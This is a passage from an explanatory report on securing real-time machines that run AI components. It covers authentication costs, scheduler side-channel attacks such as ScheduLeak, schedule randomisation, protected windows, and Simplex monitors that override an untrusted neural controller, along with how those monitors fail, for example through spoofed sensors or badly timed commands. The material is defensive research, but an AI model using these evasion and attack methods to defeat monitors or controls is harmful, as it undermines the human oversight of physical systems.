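| 1.0 ms | 8.0 ms | 97% | Missed |

The first 0.1 ms of checking delays the perception task by 1.2 ms, because the task then has to wait for a second control run. Each further 0.1 ms adds only 0.2 ms. Neither a benchmark of the check alone nor the processor's average load would show these delays. Swapping the priorities doesn't help, because with the 1 ms check, the control task would wait 4 ms for the perception task and finish after 6 ms, when its next run is already due.

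The formula's result is reliable only if its inputs are accurate, and an attacker can influence some of them. Images like TrackFlood's raise a tracker's C. For a task that starts whenever a message arrives, Tⱼ is the shortest gap between messages, and an intruder who can send messages can shorten it. A check on incoming messages therefore needs a limit on how many it processes in a given time.

### What authentication costs on a vehicle or factory network

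A message authentication code usually protects messages on a machine's internal network. The sender calculates the code from the message and a secret key it shares with the receiver, then attaches the code as a tag. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. Many cars follow the AUTOSAR standard. *CINNAMON* (2021) explains that AUTOSAR's module for secure onboard communication combines such a code with a counter that exposes replayed messages.

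An authentication code takes time to calculate and takes up space in the message. A frame on a classic CAN bus, the network that links most of a car's control units, holds only 8 bytes of data, but a full code is often 16 bytes long. In *Cumulative Message Authentication Codes for Resource-Constrained IoT Networks* (2020), researchers connected an Arduino, a cheap hobby computer, to a real car and needed 0.786 ms on average to calculate one code. For most of the methods they compared, they kept only 2 bytes of the code so that it fitted into one frame with a 6-byte message.

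A 2-byte code has 65,536 possible values. An intruder who sends 1,000 random guesses a second would get a forged message accepted about once a minute, unless the receiver notices the failures and reacts. The same flood would keep the Arduino busy checking codes 79% of the time. Car makers use faster chips, often with dedicated circuits for this calculation, so the delay in a new car should be much shorter, but the frame is still limited to 8 bytes. The researchers' method spreads parts of each code over the following messages, so the receiver can act at once on weak evidence and become more certain as further messages arrive.

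Some protocols add delay by design. *The FORA Fog Computing Platform for Industrial IoT* (2020) describes a factory network that uses one called TESLA, in which the sender reveals each key only after sending the messages that depend on it. This lets one sender serve many receivers without giving any of them a current key, but each receiver must wait for the key before checking a message. In that network, the protection raised the longest end-to-end delay of a message by 1.72 ms on average. That would be harmless for a temperature reading, but it is more than a third of the control period in the worked example.

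In *Converging Safety and Security*, Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026) measured delays in a complete industrial chain. A wireless sensor sent a reading every 50 ms to a gateway, which forwarded it to a programmable logic controller over Ethernet, Wi-Fi 6 or a private 5G network. On the link from the sensor, adding a 4-byte tag and the software that calculates it raised the average delay from 1.50 to 1.86 ms.

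The tag's size had a much larger effect than its calculation. Without protection, one wireless channel could serve eight sensors. A safety protocol, which detects lost, repeated or damaged messages, required longer frames, which cut the number to four. The 4-byte tag then cut it to two, because all devices on the channel share 37 bytes for messages sent to them. A factory that wants to keep eight sensors needs four times as many channels or a slower cycle.

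Between the gateway and the controller, the researchers measured these delays:

| Network | Average, no protection | Average, safety protocol | Average, safety protocol and encryption | Slowest, safety protocol and encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | 1.8 ms | 4.3 ms | 4.1 ms | 9.8 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 3.2 ms | 5.5 ms | 5.5 ms | 76.8 ms |
| Private 5G | 15.4 ms | 27.0 ms | 30.9 ms | 59.4 ms |

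Most of the added delay came from the safety protocol, which requires a request and a reply for every reading, so each reading takes two trips across the network. Encryption made no measurable difference on Ethernet or Wi-Fi and added about 4 ms on 5G.

For a safety function, the slowest message matters most, because a watchdog timer stops the machine if no valid message arrives in time. With a limit of 65 ms, every message on 5G would have arrived in time, but the machine would have stopped at least once on Wi-Fi, with or without encryption. Beuster and colleagues therefore consider 5G the better choice for safety, despite its higher average delay, and describe its delays as bounded. Their evidence for a bound is the slowest of 10,000 cycles, measured on a network with little other traffic. At one reading every 50 ms, that is less than ten minutes of operation. Deutsche Telekom and Ericsson,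 which both sell 5G networks, supported the work.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A shared key works inside one machine, but cars that meet on a road have never exchanged one. They need digital signatures, which a sender makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. A large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures in common use today. The United States has standardised a replacement called ML-DSA. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (El-Hadedy and Hwu, 2026) reports that new American national-security systems should use the strongest version of ML-DSA from January 2027.

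ML-DSA is awkward for real-time systems because its signing time is unpredictable. The signer produces a candidate signature, tests whether it would reveal information about the private key, and starts again if it would. The smallest version needs 4.25 attempts on average. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability, about one signature in a hundred needs more than 17 attempts. No number of attempts is guaranteed to be enough, so signing has no worst-case execution time unless the designer makes the signer give up after a fixed number. Checking a signature involves no such loop, so the receiver's work is predictable.

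On a small chip, signing times vary too much for many uses. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) reports timings for 10,000 signatures on a microcontroller of the kind used in sensors. The fastest took about 80 ms, one in a hundred took more than 584 ms, and the slowest took 1,157 ms. Such a chip can't reliably produce a signature within a 100 ms control cycle. The paper suggests either signing during idle periods, which works only if the message content is known early enough, or setting a time limit and preparing a fallback.

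A stronger processor mostly solves the speed problem, but signing can still interfere with other tasks. On the processor of a small satellite's flight computer, El-Hadedy and Hwu produced a typical signature in 0.89 ms, though slow ones took several times as long. Signing would share that processor with the task that keeps the satellite pointed correctly, which runs 100 times a second. El-Hadedy and Hwu moved the whole signing loop to a programmable chip next to the processor. The processor now makes a single request per signature and spends a fixed 0.53 ms on it, however many attempts the chip needs. In an earlier design, the processor controlled each small step, and one signature took 1.3 seconds, including about a second of waits written into the control software and at least 0.12 seconds of traffic between the two chips.

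In a ground test, two such computers exchanged 3,575 signed messages while also running pointing control and image compression. They accepted every message and missed no pointing deadline. Generating a signature still takes a random amount of time, so a message with its own deadline can be late, but this no longer makes the pointing task late.

The other problem is size. *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (2026) gives 2,420 bytes for the smallest version's signature and 1,312 bytes for its public key. A common signature today is 64 bytes. The new one would fill 303 frames on a classic CAN bus. Messages between cars carry both the signature and a certificate containing the public key, and *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) notes that a message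 too long for one radio frame has to be sent in fragments. If a message needs three fragments and each has a 5% chance of being lost, about 14% of messages arrive incomplete.

Message authentication codes with a shared key are much harder for quantum computers to break. A car can therefore keep its short tags on the internal network and use the long signatures where the parties share no key, such as for software updates and messages from other cars.

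### In every run, in idle time or after an alarm

Security work includes checking messages before using them, scanning memory for changes, clearing data that an intruder may have altered, and repeating calculations that look wrong. A designer can schedule this work within every run of a task, during idle time, or only after an alarm.

Doing security work in every run of a task gives the strongest protection, because nothing gets through unchecked, and it is easy to include in the response-time formula. It also takes the most time, because the task repeats the work thousands of times an hour, whether or not anyone attacks. In the worked example, even 0.6 ms of this work was too much.

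If the 1 ms check runs in idle time, as a separate task with the lowest priority, the control and perception tasks respond as quickly as before. By the formula, the check's own response time is 1 + 2 × 1 + 4 = 7 ms. By then, two control runs may have acted on the forged message, so the check can reveal an attack but not prevent its first effects. A busy processor may also have no idle time left. An attacker who slows the perception task with a flood of false objects would then also stop the security check.

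Starting security work after an alarm keeps the load low in normal operation and still allows a strong response. However, it requires a way to raise the alarm, and it adds a burst of work at an unpredictable time. *REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) presents a method for deciding, when the alarm goes off, how much security work the machine can handle. The method is for weakly-hard systems, in which a task may miss a limited number of deadlines.

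### How REPOSE chooses a response

The process begins with a detector that monitors how tasks execute. It may flag a task whose memory use suddenly rises, or one that runs longer than a precalculated limit, even if it hasn't missed its deadline.

REPOSE then calculates the tolerable delay. It expresses the loss of control quality as a cost,

J = αT + βΔ,

where T is the task's period, Δ is the delay before its command takes effect, and α and β are weights that depend on the machine. If the designer sets a highest acceptable cost J_max, the delay can be at most (J_max − αT)/β, and less if part of the current run is already over. A security step that keeps every task within its limit can go ahead. If a task would exceed its limit, REPOSE looks at that task's recent record. With a limit of two misses in 20 runs, the step can still go ahead if the task has missed no more than one of its last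 20 deadlines.

In the last stage, REPOSE chooses a response. A clean-up clears the fast memory that the suspicious task has used, so that altered data can't affect later runs. A restart discards the task's result and calculates it again. The most thorough response does both. If a task's worst-case execution time is C and the clean-up takes a fifth of that, the three responses take 0.2C, C and 1.2C. When none of them fits in the schedule, REPOSE leaves the schedule unchanged and alerts a human operator.

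In the worked example without the message check, cleaning up the perception task would take 0.8 ms and raise its response time to at most 6.8 ms, which still meets the deadline. A restart would take another 4 ms. If the detector raises the alarm just as the task finishes, the repeated calculation ends 10 ms after the task first became ready, 3 ms too late. It also makes the next run finish 1 ms late, so one restart uses up both permitted misses. REPOSE's rule reserves room for only one further miss, so a designer who lets late runs finish would have to count such knock-on misses separately.

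Banerjee and Hasan tested the method on 5,000 randomly generated sets of ten tasks. With the processor busy 80% of the time, they report a feasibility overhead of 0.06%, compared with 29% if no task may miss a deadline. These percentages seem to measure how often the security step doesn't fit, not the processor time it takes. A clean-up still takes 0.2C. The advantage depends on how many missed deadlines the machine tolerates, and if its deadlines are hard, REPOSE can do no better than the 29%.

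The least demanding response may not be enough. In a simulation of two masses joined by springs, an attacker corrupted the input at 2 seconds and the security step began at 3 seconds. A clean-up alone left the system in an unsafe state because the wrong result was already affecting it. A restart alone returned it to a path slightly off the correct one. Only doing both restored the normal motion.

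REPOSE rests on three assumptions that many AI-controlled machines don't meet. It assumes a single processor core, whereas a perception pipeline usually runs on several cores and a GPU. It assumes that tasks are stateless, meaning that each run depends only on its current input, but restarting a tracker would erase the history of every object it follows. It also assumes that the detector is always right. An attacker who stays below the detector's limits triggers no response, and one who triggers it repeatedly can use up the permitted misses until REPOSE can only raise an alarm. Nor would a restart stop a flood of false objects, since the restarted tracker would receive the same flood again.

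### How a regular schedule helps an intruder

Engineers make schedules regular so they can prove that tasks meet their deadlines. But if a critical task runs at the same point in every cycle, an intruder on the same computer can work out when it will run next. Some attacks work only at a particular moment, such as after a task writes a motor command but before the motor receives it.

Chen, Mohan and colleagues showed in *A Novel Side-Channel in Real-Time Schedulers* (2018) that an intruder can find that moment without special privileges. Their method, ScheduLeak, assumes a single core with fixed priorities. The intruder controls one low-priority task, can read the system clock and knows the critical task's period, which often follows from the physics of the machine. The low-priority task can't run while the critical one is running, so each moment it runs rules out one possible position of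 the critical task within its cycle. After enough cycles, few positions remain. The intruder's task stays within its normal time budget, so it causes no missed deadlines and triggers no watchdog.

The researchers tried this on a small rover whose control software updated the steering and throttle every 20 ms. A forged command worked only if it followed the genuine one within 8.3 ms, so an intruder who picked a random point in the cycle would have succeeded 41.5% of the time. After one second of observation, ScheduLeak found the right point almost exactly. The forged commands then controlled the rover 85% of the time, and the program that sent them used only 2.6% of the processor.

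In a second test, a simulated drone ran its control software on real hardware. The intruder used the timing to measure the image-processing task's memory use, and could tell when the drone was taking high-resolution pictures. Together with the flight route, this revealed which places the drone was sent to photograph. Across thousands of simulated task sets, ScheduLeak found the exact timing in more than 97% of cases if the intruder's task could observe the whole cycle. It did worse with many tasks and a lightly loaded processor.

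The rover was easy to attack partly because its motor board accepted commands from any program on the computer. If the control task had signed its commands with a key that other programs couldn't read, knowing the right moment would have helped the intruder little. Signing would have required the kind of check that takes 1 ms in the worked example, and it would not have protected the drone, where the intruder only watched.

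Changing the scheduling rule doesn't reliably stop the leak. Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, the task with the nearest deadline runs first, so no task always has priority over another, and ScheduLeak does little better than guessing. But *On Scheduler Side-Channels in Dynamic-Priority Real-Time Systems* (Chen, Mohan and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to use only observations in which the critical task would have had priority, and regains almost all of the original precision.

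A designer can also choose periods that reveal less to an intruder. An untrusted task whose period is a multiple of the critical task's always runs at about the same point in the critical task's cycle, so an intruder using it can observe little of the rest. When the intruder could observe only 40 to 50% of the cycle, the attack's success rate fell to 60%. But periods usually follow from what the machine has to do, and changing them in an existing product means repeating its timing analysis.

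### Shuffling the schedule and adding noise

Schedule randomisation makes the critical task run at less regular times. When tasks have time to spare before their deadlines, the scheduler sometimes runs a less urgent one first. *REORDER* (2018) does this for earliest-deadline-first systems, and *TaskShuffler++* (2019) refines an earlier method that used the same kind of priority inversion.

The two projects also propose ways to measure how unpredictable a schedule is. *REORDER* uses the schedule's entropy, an average measure of uncertainty. *TaskShuffler++* argues for min-entropy, which depends only on the intruder's best guess. Suppose a task runs at one particular moment half the time and otherwise at one of 100 equally likely moments. Its entropy is 4.3 bits, about the same as for 20 equally likely moments, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an intruder who always guesses the most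 likely moment is right half the time. Min-entropy is the better measure for a machine that one well-timed command can push off the road.

A scheduler can randomise the order of tasks and still meet every deadline if it first calculates how long each task can wait. Randomisation makes response times less regular and increases switching between tasks. It also uses the same spare time as other security work. With a 0.5 ms message check, the perception task in the worked example finishes exactly at its deadline in the worst case, so no less urgent task can run ahead of it.

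The more serious weakness is that an unpredictable schedule can still be unsafe. An intruder who wants to overwrite a motor command needs to run soon after the control task, and random shuffling will sometimes put the intruder's task there. Sain and colleagues cite earlier findings that randomising without regard to the attack can make critical tasks more vulnerable. *Enhancing Attack Resilience in Real-Time Systems through Variable Control Task Sampling Rates* (2024) therefore proposes a randomisation policy that accounts for the attack and still meets every task's deadline.

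Another approach delays each run by a random amount drawn from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with long tails. This can hide the schedule well, but some delays can be long enough to make a task miss a hard deadline. If the curve's scale is 1 ms, one run in 40 is delayed by more than 3 ms. A task with 3 ms to spare that runs 100 times a second would miss two or three deadlines every second. Cutting off the tail prevents these misses but hides the schedule less well.

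Sain and colleagues replace the random delays with planned ones in a system called SecureRT. They first calculate the longest delay that keeps every task on time, then the longest that keeps the control cost within 5% of normal, which can be much shorter. In one of their examples, a control task could start 6 ms late without any task missing a deadline, but a delay of more than 3 ms pushed the control cost past the 5% limit. A solver then picks a delay for each run so that untrusted tasks run as little as possible in the dangerous period after the control task.

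For a task that keeps a car on its planned path, the solver produced a sequence of ten delays between 0 and 8 ms, which repeats every 200 ms. This cut the time in which an untrusted task could interfere from 45 to 18 ms per sequence. In an attack simulated on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, the car's controller stayed close to normal with the planned delays. With random Laplace delays, some forged commands got through and the control cost kept rising. SecureRT's developers ran this comparison themselves, on one set of tasks. SecureRT also starts its delays only after a detector detects the attack, and an intruder who stays long enough could learn the repeating sequence.

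### Protected time windows

The most direct defence is to keep untrusted tasks off the processor while they could do harm. *SchedGuard* (Chen, Kloda and colleagues, 2021) modifies Linux so that untrusted programs can't run for a set time after the critical task finishes. The researchers tested it on a model car that was supposed to drive straight while an intruder tried to steer it to the right. Without protection, the car turned sharply. As they lengthened the blocked period, the car turned less sharply and less smoothly, because genuine commands now alternated with forged ones.

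*SchedGuard* makes the critical task look longer to an intruder than it is. A task that ran for at least 19 ms appeared to take 30 to 34 ms when a 10 ms window followed it. *SchedGuard* doesn't hide when the task starts, and ScheduLeak still found that time with only minor errors. The protection covers only attacks that come after the critical task, so an intruder can still tamper with the task's input beforehand. The designer also has to know how long the danger lasts, because a window that is too short leaves the end of that period unprotected.

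Windows take up a lot of processor time. A window would have to block untrusted programs for more than 40% of every 20 ms cycle to cover the 8.3 ms in which the ScheduLeak rover was vulnerable. The strictest version of *SchedGuard* lets no other task run during the window, so a lower-priority task is delayed as if the critical task took longer. In the worked example, a 1 ms window after each control run makes the perception task respond in 8 ms and miss its deadline, as the 1 ms message check did.

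A milder version blocks only untrusted tasks during the window. If the perception task counts as trusted, its response time stays at 5 ms. *Enhancing Attack Resilience in Real-Time Systems* notes that untrusted tasks frequently miss their deadlines under this version, though this may not matter for a program that writes log files.

The delay matters a great deal if the untrusted task is the perception network, which a supplier may have trained on data that nobody has fully checked. The machine needs the network's output on time, but the network can't safely run alongside the control task, so the window that protects the motor command also makes the car's perception too late. The designer could give the network its own core or virtual machine so it no longer has to wait for the window to end. The control task would still have to check whether the network's output can be trusted.

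## Can a simple controller keep an untrusted AI safe?

A control task can check where a neural network's output is taking the machine, even though it can't redo the network's work to check the output itself. The Simplex architecture does this with a safety monitor and two controllers. A capable but untrusted controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. If the machine gets too close to a state from which it couldn't recover, the monitor switches control to a simple trusted controller.

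### Upgrading a factory that can't afford to stop

The design dates from the 1990s, when the untrusted component was usually new software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a better production process. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control software had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

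A common protection was to run the same program on several computers and use the majority's output. This helps when a computer breaks, but not when the program contains a mistake, because every copy has the same mistake. It also makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade one of three computers, the two old ones outvote it, and if they upgrade two, the new version outvotes the old one even when the new version has a bug.

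Sha and colleagues proposed keeping a different, well-tried program alongside the new one. The two programs can produce different outputs as long as both meet the safety requirements. An oxygen mask is a similar backup for a pressurised aircraft cabin, much less comfortable but able to keep passengers alive.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but has been proved correct. The computer runs the fast program with a time limit and then checks that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the final list is always correct no matter how faulty the fast program is.

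Controllers are harder to check, because there is often no quick way to tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha proposes that the monitor allow any command, right or wrong, that leaves the machine in a state the simple controller can handle. The Boeing 777 applies this idea. Its normal flight-control software was new, but its backup uses control laws from the older 747, and the aircraft should stay within conditions the backup can stabilise.

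This works only if the monitor and the simple controller always run on time and faults in the untrusted software can't corrupt them. The simple controller must also work correctly despite those faults.

### The region from which the machine can recover

An accident can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. The car in the pedestrian example needs 12.1 m to stop from 50 km/h, so if it is still travelling at that speed 10 m from the pedestrian, no controller can stop it in time. A monitor that waited for a collision, or even for the last metre, would switch to the safe controller too late. The monitor therefore needs a definition of the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the safe controller can still return the machine to safety.

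For a machine that has to balance, the state x is a list of numbers such as angles and speeds. Engineers often approximate the recoverable region as the states for which

xᵀPx < 1.

P is a table of weights, and xᵀPx is a weighted sum of the squares and products of the numbers in x. This sum serves as an instability index. It is zero at perfect balance and grows as the machine moves away from it. Engineers choose P so that the index keeps falling while the safe controller runs the machine. If the index starts below 1, it then stays below 1 and the machine returns to balance.

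A hypothetical machine has only two numbers in its state, its tilt in degrees and the speed at which the tilt is growing. Its index is (tilt/10)² + (speed/50)².

| Tilt | Speed | Index | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 10°/s | 0.08 | The AI can take control |
| 6° | 30°/s | 0.72 | The AI can keep control but can't regain it |
| 6° | 45°/s | 1.17 | Recovery is no longer guaranteed |

The last two rows have the same tilt, so a monitor that looked only at tilt would treat them alike.

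The AI can't regain control at 0.72 because the threshold for returning control is lower than the threshold for taking it away. If the monitor gave control back as soon as the index fell below 1, the network's next bad command could push it above 1 again, and control would switch back and forth many times a second. Rapid switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller could balance it alone. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) return control only when the index falls below 0.1, a value they chose by experiment. The index grows with the square of the distance from balance, so 0.1 corresponds to about a third of the way from balance to the edge of the region.

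In the traditional version of the design, the backup stays in charge permanently once it takes over, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. That is reasonable for a faulty upgrade, which engineers will want to remove anyway. It makes less sense for a neural network that is usually right, because one bad image would leave the robot without its AI until someone intervened.

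### Two virtual machines on one chip

Nesti and colleagues built the architecture on a single chip with four main processor cores. A hypervisor called CLARE divides the chip into two virtual machines. One runs Linux and the neural network on three cores. The other runs a small real-time operating system, the safety monitor and the safe controller on the remaining core. This second machine also handles all access to the sensors and motor, so the network receives measurements through one channel and returns a number through another instead of accessing the hardware directly.

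The system was tested on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a rod swings freely at the arm's end. The controller has to keep the rod upright. This task doesn't require a neural network, but it is a good test of timing because the rod falls so quickly.

Every 4 ms, the control task measures the angles, sends the state to the Linux side, calculates the safe controller's own command and reads the network's latest command. Every 2 ms, the monitor checks which of the two commands should go to the motor. It has the highest priority on its core, so no other task there delays it. Calculating the instability index took less than 0.4 microseconds, far less time than most security checks take on a small processor.

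The round trip to the network and back was much slower, taking between 0.29 and 3.98 ms over 10,000 samples, including the network's calculation. The slowest trip left about 0.02 ms of the 4 ms period. If each sample was one control cycle, the measurements cover only 40 seconds of operation, so an answer might well arrive late in a longer test. The network also had only 769 adjustable parameters, whereas vision-language-action models commonly have billions. The design can tolerate a late answer, but if answers are often late, the safe controller will run the system most of the time.

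When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network's response drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which steadied the pendulum, and then switched back to the network.

### Wrong, late and hijacked outputs

If the network gives a wrong command, the state moves towards the edge of the recoverable region and the safe controller takes over. The monitor doesn't have to identify the cause, so the same switch works for a printed patch, a backdoor or poor training.

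If the answer is late, the monitor finds no new message in the channel and uses the safe controller's command, which is already available. A latency attack can therefore take the network out of use but can't leave the motor waiting for it. The designer does have to reserve time for the backup. In *Assurance and Security for AI CPS*, de Niz (2022) gives the condition

R_AI ≤ D − R_safe,

where D is the deadline, R_AI is the untrusted task's longest response time and R_safe is the trusted task's. If the deadline is 100 ms and the trusted task may need 5 ms, the system has to stop waiting for the AI after 95 ms.

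An intruder who takes over the Linux side can send any command but, if the isolation holds, can't reach the motor or change the monitor. The monitor handles malicious and mistaken commands in the same way, which is a big advantage over defences that have to recognise a particular attack.

However, the switch prevents only the harms that its region rules out. The robot that cut the plastic hand in the MuTRAP demonstration could have done so without losing its balance or exceeding a speed limit. A drone can fly stably to the wrong place. An attacker can also trigger the switch on purpose to keep the machine in its limited backup mode, which may be their only goal.

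### The prediction that the pendulum left out

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the pendulum's monitor checks the current state but not the state that the next command will produce. In the invented example, a tilt of 6° and a speed of 38°/s give an index of 0.94, so the AI may stay in control. If one bad command adds 5°/s within the next 4 ms, the index rises to about 1.1. By the time the monitor detects this, the safe controller may be unable to recover.

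A full guarantee requires the monitor to predict the system's state one step ahead and judge that predicted state. The researchers left this out because time and computing resources were limited, and because they had cautiously underestimated the region from which the safe controller can recover. The problem that prediction guards against never occurred in their experiments. They also varied the numbers in their model by 5% and sampled points along the edge of the region, and found none from which the safe controller couldn't recover.

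Those tests are reassuring about accidents but provide less evidence about attacks. A network that makes ordinary mistakes is unlikely to give the worst possible command at the worst possible moment, but an intruder on the Linux side can wait until the index is 0.99 and then send that command. If prediction takes too long, a designer could lower the switching threshold until no single command can take the machine from below the threshold to outside the region, though the network would then have to hand over to the simple controller more often.

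### A rover in a corridor

The second test used a wheeled rover that had to drive through a corridor about 20 m long with two bends and a few obstacles. A neural network steered the rover using distances measured by lidar. The monitor ignored the camera and used only the lidar, which can't detect what is printed on a sign.

It is hard to write equations for everything a rover might run into, so the monitor used zones instead of an instability index. As an obstacle got closer, the safe controller capped the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers tuned the zones by driving the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms lidar cycle. At top speed, the rover would travel about 0.3 m in that time before it began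 to brake.

Nesti and colleagues simulated an attack by doubling the network's output from outside, which raised the rover's maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, but the zones limited its speed near the walls, and it finished the course without a safety stop. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that this might not count as a real cyberattack. They had built the doubling function into the software, and nobody tried to break out of the untrusted virtual machine. Both sides of the rover's computer also ran Linux, so the test provides little evidence about how a monitor would perform on a real-time system.

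The side zones have a more basic weakness. The corridor was only about 2 m wide, and wider zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. The researchers considered narrow zones sufficient partly because the network couldn't command more than 1 m/s. But that limit was part of the untrusted component, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover didn't hit a wall, but a safety argument should still hold if the untrusted component behaves as badly as it can.

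Three of the authors are board members or shareholding employees of Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor, but their account of the difficulties is candid. Dividing sensors and ports between the two sides took repeated attempts, and the rover's safe side needed two cores, while the pendulum's needed one.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

The best evidence that a monitor can save lives comes from an aircraft in which the untrusted controller was a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). The jet recovered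 less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Run-time assurance is the aerospace term for systems that check a controller during operation and override it if necessary. The Simplex architecture is one example. The approach is attractive for AI because airworthiness rules are so strict. Commercial aircraft makers must address any dangerous failure more likely than about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is over 100,000 years, so flight tests alone can't show that a neural network is that reliable. With run-time assurance, the strictest proof concerns the monitor and the backup, and engineers don't have to repeat it each time they retrain the network.

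Hobbs and colleagues caution that a monitor does not justify installing a controller that nobody has confidence in. They also caution that the monitor's guarantee comes from a mathematical model of the machine, so it can fail if the real machine behaves differently. The car that stops in 12.1 m on a dry road would need about 48 m on ice, if braking there slows it by only 2 m/s². A monitor still using the dry-road model would classify many states as recoverable when the car could no longer stop in time.

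The F-16 case also involved no attacker. It shows that an automatic backup can take over in time, but not that the backup would keep working if someone tried to disable it.

### Attacking a helicopter from inside

The Unmanned Little Bird is a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. One computer controls the flight, and another, the mission computer, communicates with the ground and manages equipment such as a camera. In 2013, the American defence research agency DARPA hired a red team, a group of professional attackers, to test it. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team compromised the original software within an hour. The attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

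Researchers and Boeing engineers then rebuilt much of the software under a DARPA programme called HACMS. They put the mission computer's programs on seL4, a very small operating-system kernel that can also act as a hypervisor. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) explains that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and a computer-checked proof that the code meets its specification. Further proofs show that a program can't change data it has no permission to change. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, inside its own virtual machine. Klein and colleagues call this the weakest part of the system and say they expected it to contain flaws.

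DARPA's case study *HACMS* describes the tests that followed. The red team had six weeks to break in and failed. The organisers then placed the attackers inside the camera's partition with full administrator rights there, and they still couldn't get out. They failed again during a flight with two test pilots on board. The red team had access to the source code. Its members had also attended design meetings, as Kathleen Fisher notes in *Formal Methods at Scale*.

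Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks on the helicopter in flight. In one, the attackers used an infected USB device to try to spread a virus from the data logger to other software and disable the camera. In the other, they used malicious camera software to try to change the helicopter's route and send it into simulated forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed, although the attackers compromised some subsystems. The helicopter continued to fly safely, and the flight tests found no loss of real-time performance.

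This is much stronger evidence for isolation than the rover test, because skilled attackers started from inside a real aircraft's system. However, the evidence comes from people who built or paid for the system. DARPA's claim that the hackers were mathematically guaranteed to stay in their partition also goes further than the proofs. The proofs leave out timing channels, in which a program learns something from when others run, as ScheduLeak does. Klein and colleagues say that the link from their proofs to the security of the whole helicopter was still an informal argument. The team also assumed that authorised operators are trustworthy and that nobody can prevent radio jamming.

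The camera software was in much the same position as an AI perception model would be. Isolation stopped an attacker there from rewriting the flight software, but the attacker could still send false data in the correct format through the permitted channel, so the mission software had to check whatever arrived. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) combines seL4 with run-time monitors on drones because some stealthy attacks threaten a system that relies on only one of the two. Collins Aerospace (2025) came closer to the AI case by running autonomy software in a virtual machine on seL4, in laboratory tests with a simulated aircraft.

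### When the monitor's own sensors are wrong

A monitor calculates the instability index from measurements that an attacker may be able to falsify. Suppose the invented balancing machine is really tilted by 9° and moving at 30°/s, which gives an index of 1.17. If a false signal makes the tilt sensor report 5°, the monitor calculates 0.61 and leaves the AI in control. The safe controller would do no better, because it would be using the same false reading.

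Nesti and colleagues recognise this problem in their rover. A spoofed lidar could make an obstacle appear farther away than it is, so they recommend, but did not build, a separate module that detects sensor faults.

One remedy is to give the monitor a second type of sensor that the AI doesn't use. It has to be independent, unlike the inertial systems that took corrections from a false satellite position. A designer can also shrink the recoverable region by the largest plausible sensor error, but this offers little protection against an attacker who can cause a larger one.

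A machine that detects a sensor failure can switch to a slower mode. In de Niz's example, a vehicle's lidar sees 20 m ahead and its sonar sees 5 m. The vehicle can brake at 10 m/s², so it may drive at up to 20 m/s with the lidar and 10 m/s with the sonar. If the lidar fails at full speed and the vehicle brakes at once, it needs 15 m to slow to 10 m/s, which leaves exactly the 5 m that the sonar covers. These figures allow no time for detecting the failure, and a spoofed lidar gives no failure signal, so it matters a great deal how quickly the machine can detect the attack.

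### Shared memory and accelerators

Two virtual machines on one chip still share hardware. If the AI fills the shared cache or uses most of the memory bandwidth, the monitor can stall, as NVIDIA's reserved core did. CLARE can divide the cache between the virtual machines and guarantee each a share of memory bandwidth, but a network with 769 parameters uses little of either.

A larger model would need an accelerator such as a GPU, and Nesti and colleagues left accelerators to future work. Many accelerators can read and write memory without going through the processor. Unless the hardware restricts which memory they can reach, an intruder who controls an accelerator's driver might use the accelerator to overwrite the monitor. Klein and colleagues mention hardware units that impose such restrictions. The safety argument would then also have to show that the unit is set up correctly.

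A designer can avoid most of this sharing by running the monitor on its own computer, as was done with the helicopter's flight control. That adds weight, cost and power consumption, which matter more in a small drone than in a helicopter. The two computers still need a connection, and the trusted one has to check the data it receives through it.

### Tasks with no simple safe controller

The rover could treat anything close to it as an obstacle and stop, but many tasks have no rule that simple. A kitchen robot should put a knife into an apple but not into a hand, and telling them apart takes a perception model, the kind of component the monitor was supposed to do without. A car that brakes for every object ahead would also brake for a drifting plastic bag. Some machines, such as a drone in the air, can't simply stop.

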